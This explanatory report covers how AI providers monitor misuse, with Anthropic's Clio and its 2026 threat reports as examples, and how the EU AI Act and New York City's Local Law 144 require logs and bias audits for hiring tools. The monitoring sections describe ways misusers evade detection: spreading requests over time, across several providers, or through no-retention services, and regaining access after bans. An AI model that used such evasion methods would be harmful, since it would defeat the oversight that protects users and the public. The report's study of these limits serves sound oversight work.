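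In a privacy test of Clio on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final groups. The strength of this result depends on the number of groups, which is much smaller than the number of conversations. If there were 100 groups, for example, finding none would still be consistent with private information in up to about 3% of groups overall. The test also used ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show how well Clio would withstand a deliberate attempt to extract private information from its output. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines such attempts.

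When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a group back to individual accounts. The privacy test therefore does not apply to these investigations.

In one investigation, Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. Staff examined the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues wrote that Anthropic did not take automatic action based only on Clio's groups, because a group might include innocent users.

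Anthropic also used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged job applications and discussions of the game Dungeons & Dragons, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. But the researchers treated the model's ratings as correct, so they would not have noticed mistakes that the model and the classifiers shared.

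Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. In 2025 Anthropic described a related method, hierarchical summarisation, for monitoring models that operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction and then writes an overview of the summaries. The overview can reveal harm that is visible only across many interactions.

### The threat reports of 2026

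Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state agencies to individuals.

In several other cases, individual requests revealed little. A buyer in Russia used Claude to arrange purchases of goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each price enquiry, tender document and supplier search seemed "individually mundane". Another operator used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, talking to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The apps advertised their service as fully human, but Anthropic could not detect that deception from any single exchange.

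Request filters sometimes provide the first lead. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study a virus. The classifier had already stopped the related exchanges, but Anthropic was worried enough to investigate further and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it.

Other leads come from outside Anthropic. OpenAI, which has published its own threat reports since 2024, told Anthropic about people who had returned to misusing its platform. That tip led Anthropic to an account that was producing political posts about Kenya in batches of 50, written to look like the views of ordinary citizens. A tip from outside investigators led Anthropic to another operation, which served a Russian-backed radio station in the Central African Republic.

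Anthropic has also studied 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches. This study and the threat reports cover only misuse that Anthropic detected, so they can't be used to measure how common misuse is. If detection improved, the number of bans could rise even while misuse fell. Anthropic also chose the cases in its 2026 threat report because they were notable or new, so they do not represent typical misuse.

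### The limits of monitoring by a provider

When evidence of misuse accumulates over many requests, the provider has already answered most of them by the time the evidence is strong. In the invented example, the probability of misuse reaches 96% after 80 requests, which an automated attacker could send in 40 seconds at two requests a second. A reviewer who opened the case an hour later would find about 7,200 requests. The provider could automatically suspend accounts until someone reviewed them, but if it did so when the probability reached 1.4%, nearly everyone it suspended would be an ordinary user.

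The provider also has to keep data long enough to connect the requests. If an attacker spread 80 requests evenly over eight months, a provider that deleted its logs after 30 days would never have more than about ten of them, and the probability would stay at about 0.006%. Longer storage would help investigators, but it would also expose more of other users' conversations to staff, courts and thieves.

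Some business customers have agreements that the provider will not retain their conversations. A law firm or hospital may have good reasons to want such an agreement. Anthropic excluded some of these customers from Clio even for safety investigations. Filters can still check each exchange as it happens, but investigators cannot reread it later or compare it with other conversations. The platform for virus researchers used a no-retention service to hide its content. Anthropic now argues that providers need to retain some data and know who their users are to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

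One actor can also use several providers. The dating apps used Claude for the conversations, another company's model to suggest replies to paid human workers, and a third model to edit pictures. If an attacker divided the 80 requests in the example equally between four providers, each would see 20 and calculate a probability of 0.04%. The providers could detect more misuse by sharing what they knew, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in the Kenyan case, but sharing whole conversations would spread users' private information to more companies.

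A ban may not last, either. The operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributed to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. One political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. The hacker's requests were mixed with the customers' own, so banning an account for its behaviour could have cut off a victim of the theft.

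The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable equipment can run the model privately, where no provider can monitor it. Even a monitored model can help build something that later runs without it. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards, but the platform ran on local models. Anthropic's ban on the consultant disrupted further work with Claude but could not stop the platform.

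## What two laws require: the EU AI Act and New York City's hiring law

Companies voluntarily adopted most of the checks and records described so far, but the European Union's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 make some of them compulsory. Both laws cover software that scores or selects job applicants, but they require different evidence about it.

### Duties for high-risk systems in the EU

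The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies many of its strictest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices, and AI used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. If an employer buys a tool that ranks applicants, the software company is the provider and the employer is the deployer.

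| Article | Duty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically | Each use of the system |
| 19 and 26 | Providers and deployers keep the logs they control | Each use, for at least six months |
| 14 | People can oversee the system and override it | One result at a time, during use |
| 15 | The provider declares the system's accuracy and makes it robust | Many results together |
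| 72 | The provider monitors the system after selling it | Many results, throughout the system's life |
| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents | One event, after the harm |
| 86 | The deployer explains a decision to the person affected | One decision, afterwards |

*Article 12*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, states that a high-risk system must allow the "automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". The logs must include events that help identify risks and major changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it.

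The Act specifies the minimum contents of logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. The provider of a hiring tool has to decide for itself which events are relevant. If it logged only when the tool ran, nobody could use the log to review a rejected application.

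Providers and deployers must both keep the logs they control for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Article 19 sets this minimum for providers, and Article 26, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, sets it for deployers. A log kept for six months would still have existed when Jake Moffatt complained to Air Canada about its chatbot, but it could have been deleted long before the tribunal's decision. An airline's chatbot is unlikely to count as high-risk, but hiring disputes can also last longer than six months.

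Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The European Commission's *Article 26* adds that deployers must have competent people oversee the system and must inform the people whose cases it helps decide. A recruiter who overrides a wrong score acts as a manual guardrail, but recruiters may come to trust the scores too readily, and they usually look at one application at a time.

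Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the system's instructions. The Act sets no minimum figure, and an overall rate can hide large differences between groups. For example, if one group makes up 80% of applicants, a hiring tool that correctly assesses 95% of that group and 70% of everyone else has an overall accuracy of 90%.

After selling a system, the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance, following a written plan. It must also report serious incidents to the authorities. The annotated copy of *Article 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines these as incidents or malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to certain kinds of harm, including deaths and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination by a hiring tool could therefore be a serious incident, but the provider might discover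 it only by comparing many decisions.

The Act comes closest to requiring a guardrail in a new rule that is not limited to high-risk systems. From 2 December 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, will prohibit AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It will also prohibit providers from releasing other systems that could foreseeably generate such material, unless those systems have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The lawmakers' examples include prompt guardrails, content filters and ways to detect abuse. Providers will also have to correct misuse that they observe or that others report, so they cannot rely only on blocking requests.

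### The right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the deployer must provide these explanations. The right covers decisions based on the output of any Annex III system except those used for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

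Suppose a hiring tool gives an applicant 61 points, and the employer invites everyone with at least 65 to an interview. The employer could explain that no recruiter had read her application and that she had lost ten points for a missing certificate. If she had included the certificate, she could show that the tool had made a mistake and that she should have been invited. The employer could give this explanation only if it had kept, or could obtain, the score, the cut-off and the reason for the deduction. She could not learn from the explanation whether the tool rejected more women than men.

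The European consumer organisation BEUC campaigned for this right, and its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If an employer said only that "software assisted with the assessment", the applicant would know the tool's role but have nothing to check.

An opinion article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 can still be useful even if the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already contains a right to an explanation. One difference is that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without a person, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions by a recruiter who considers the tool's score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

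### Postponed duties and late standards

The EU had planned to apply most of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for systems in products that Annex I covers.

The postponed part of the Act includes Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26, but not Articles 72, 73 and 86. The general date of 2 August 2026 therefore still applies to those three, as Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets out. On a literal reading, they are already in force, but they may have little practical effect yet because the amended Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed dates, unless they later undergo "significant changes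 in their designs".

A hiring tool on sale today therefore appears to be exempt until at least December 2027, and possibly for much longer. Its provider could sell it to new customers after that date without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design stayed the same. But high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design has changed.

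The delay in standards matters because Article 12 gives little detail. Companies that follow a standard the EU has formally recognised are presumed to comply with the rules it covers. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC were drafting a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Without a recognised standard, two providers of similar hiring tools could keep very different logs and both believe they had complied. OpenTelemetry's common field names could make the logs easier to compare, but using them creates no presumption of compliance.

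Guidance on monitoring will also come late. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The amendment replaced that template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring tools begin.

### New York's yearly bias audit

New York's law has been in force longer. The city council passed *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (City of New York, 2021) as an amendment to the city's administrative code, and it took effect in July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates for jobs or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

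The auditor compares results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For a tool that selects candidates, the calculation has two steps:

selection rate = number selected ÷ number of applicants

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

In this invented example, 100 people apply from each of two groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 40 | 25 |
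| Rejected | 60 | 75 |
| Selection rate | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Impact ratio | 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 1 | 0.25 ÷ 0.40 = 0.625 |

Under its "four-fifths rule", the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal employment law, generally treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection process disadvantages a group. The rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.625 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might break other laws against discrimination.

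Nobody could detect the difference between the groups from a single decision. A reviewer who opened a rejected application from group B might find a score below the cut-off, just as in one from group A. Rejections are only 1.25 times as common in group B, so a single rejection is very weak evidence of bias. A guardrail that checked each decision separately could not identify which rejections had caused the gap.

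The impact ratio also does not show whether the tool wronged any particular applicant. At group A's selection rate, the tool would have selected 15 more people from group B, but the figures do not show which of the 75 rejected people those would be. All 75 rejections might even be justified, for example if fewer people in group B had a licence the job required. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since a difference of 15 percentage points between groups of this size has a margin of error of about 13 points.

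A ratio of 1 also does not prove that a tool is fair to individuals. A tool that chose 40 people from each group at random would have a ratio of 1 but would reject many of the best applicants.

### How pooling and missing data change the ratio

An audit can combine data from different jobs, and even from several employers that use the same tool. Combining the data can create a difference between groups that does not exist in any one job. In the table below, the tool treats both groups equally in each job, but most of group B applied for the job that was harder to get.

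| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio for group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 36 of 80 (45%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 1 |
| Job 2 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 1 |
| Both jobs | 40 of 100 (40%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.625 |

Pooling can also hide a difference. Suppose one employer selects 40% of one group and 25% of another, with 100 applicants in each group. The auditor adds data from other employers, which had 4,000 applicants in each group and selected 40% of both. The combined impact ratio is 0.99, so a reader would not see the gap at the first employer.

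For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of the whole sample, but employers may use a much higher cut-off. If groups A and B each had 100 people, and 50 in each scored above the median, the impact ratio would be 1. If the employer then interviewed only the 20 highest scorers, 16 from group A and four from group B, the ratio at that stage would be 0.25.

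Many applicants do not state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose group A has a selection rate of 40%, group B has 36 selected out of 100, and the groups of another 50 applicants are unknown. The published impact ratio for group B would be 0.9. If all 50 belonged to group B, it could be as low as 0.6 or as high as 1.43, depending on how many of them the tool selected:

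lowest ratio = (36 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.40 = 0.6

highest ratio = (86 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.40 = 1.43

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, applied this method to real audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if everyone with missing data belonged to one group, which they consider unlikely. When they instead assumed that these applicants were distributed among the groups like the other applicants, the share fell to 28%.

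### The audits employers posted

New York had no central collection of audits, so Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for them. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The audits covered only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report had found that more than 98% of the Fortune 500 used software to process job applications.

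| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports that used data from real applicants | 75% |
| Reports that used test data | 16% |
| Reports in which the type of data was unclear | 9% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits missing the race or sex of some applicants | 83% |
| Audits in which the researchers could not identify the jobs involved | 62% |

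Under the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot be above 1, because each group's selection rate is divided by the highest group's rate. Some auditors instead divided by the rate of a group that did not have the highest, often because they disagreed about which groups to include. The law also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so many audits gave no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants.

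Some of the test data had little connection with real hiring. One audit used randomly generated scores for invented applicants. Such scores would probably produce similar results for every group, even if the tool favored some groups when scoring real applications.

The finding that 53% of audits had a ratio below 0.8 does not mean that half of the tools were biased, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios, some for very small groups. Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, which found that 96% of individual ratios in a smaller set of reports were above 0.8. If an audit had 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, it would have a 56% chance of containing at least one ratio below 0.8.

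Some companies made much stronger claims about their results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it had no demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

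Old results were also hard to recover, because some employers posted each new audit at the same web address as the previous one. The researchers found only 13 successors from 2024 for the 25 reports from 2023. They recommend that employers send audits to a public agency, which would keep every version in one place in a machine-readable format.

### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, relying mainly on complaints. In a review published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

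The Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 posted audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. The Comptroller blamed the difference partly on the department's failure to use its own enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office.

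The department agreed to most of the recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff, write procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. DLA Piper, a law firm that advises employers on such rules, expects stricter enforcement as a result. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

Better handling of complaints may not be enough, because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and has little reason to suspect that the tool rejects one group more often than another. Applicants can more easily notice that an employer has posted no audit, but that does not prove a breach. An employer has to commission an audit only if it relies entirely on the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking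 the law or exempt from it, an uncertainty that Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

### Records or a yearly statistic

The EU relies chiefly on records and continuing duties, while New York relies on a statistic that an auditor calculates once a year.

| For a hiring tool | EU AI Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Logs, declared accuracy and monitoring results | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios |
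| Timing | Throughout the system's life | Once a year |
| Who checks it | The provider and deployer, with supervision by authorities | An independent auditor, with enforcement by the city |
| What a rejected applicant can obtain | An explanation of the decision | The published summary of group results |
| Evidence about how the law works | Almost none, because the main duties have been postponed | Academic research and the Comptroller's review |

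The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data, and the 2026 amendment lets deployers do so too. Both may use sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnicity, if other data would not be enough and they follow strict rules on security and deletion. But the Act does not require anyone to publish an impact ratio, and it lets providers of hiring tools assess their own compliance before sale. Among the systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can currently be subject to outside assessment.

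Like New York City's hiring law, a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits. Large developers of the most advanced AI models will have to undergo one every year from 2028.

Critics of record-keeping rules often say that companies will store logs nobody reads. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that most mid-sized companies have record-keeping policies but often cannot show that these policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An employer in that position might keep its logs for six months but still be unable to explain a decision to an applicant.

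Defenders of the EU's approach can answer that the Act also requires deployers to monitor their systems and providers to analyse how those systems perform. Unread logs are also useful if a dispute arises later. For some systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office can order the company to retain data and explain how the system works. These answers are reasonable but untested, because authorities have not yet had to enforce the main duties.

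Critics of New York's law mainly object that employers decide whether it applies to them and have considerable freedom over the data. An employer that ranked candidates 40% on a tool's score and 60% on an interview would need no audit, even if the score changed who got the job. The EU also lets providers decide that some Annex III systems are not high-risk, but they must document their reasons and register the system. They cannot use this exemption for a system that profiles people, as many hiring tools do.

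Even so, New York employers had to publish their audit results, so Gerchick and colleagues could find impossible ratios, missing data and random scores in them. The logs that the EU requires will mostly stay with companies, so outsiders will have to depend on the authorities to find similar faults.
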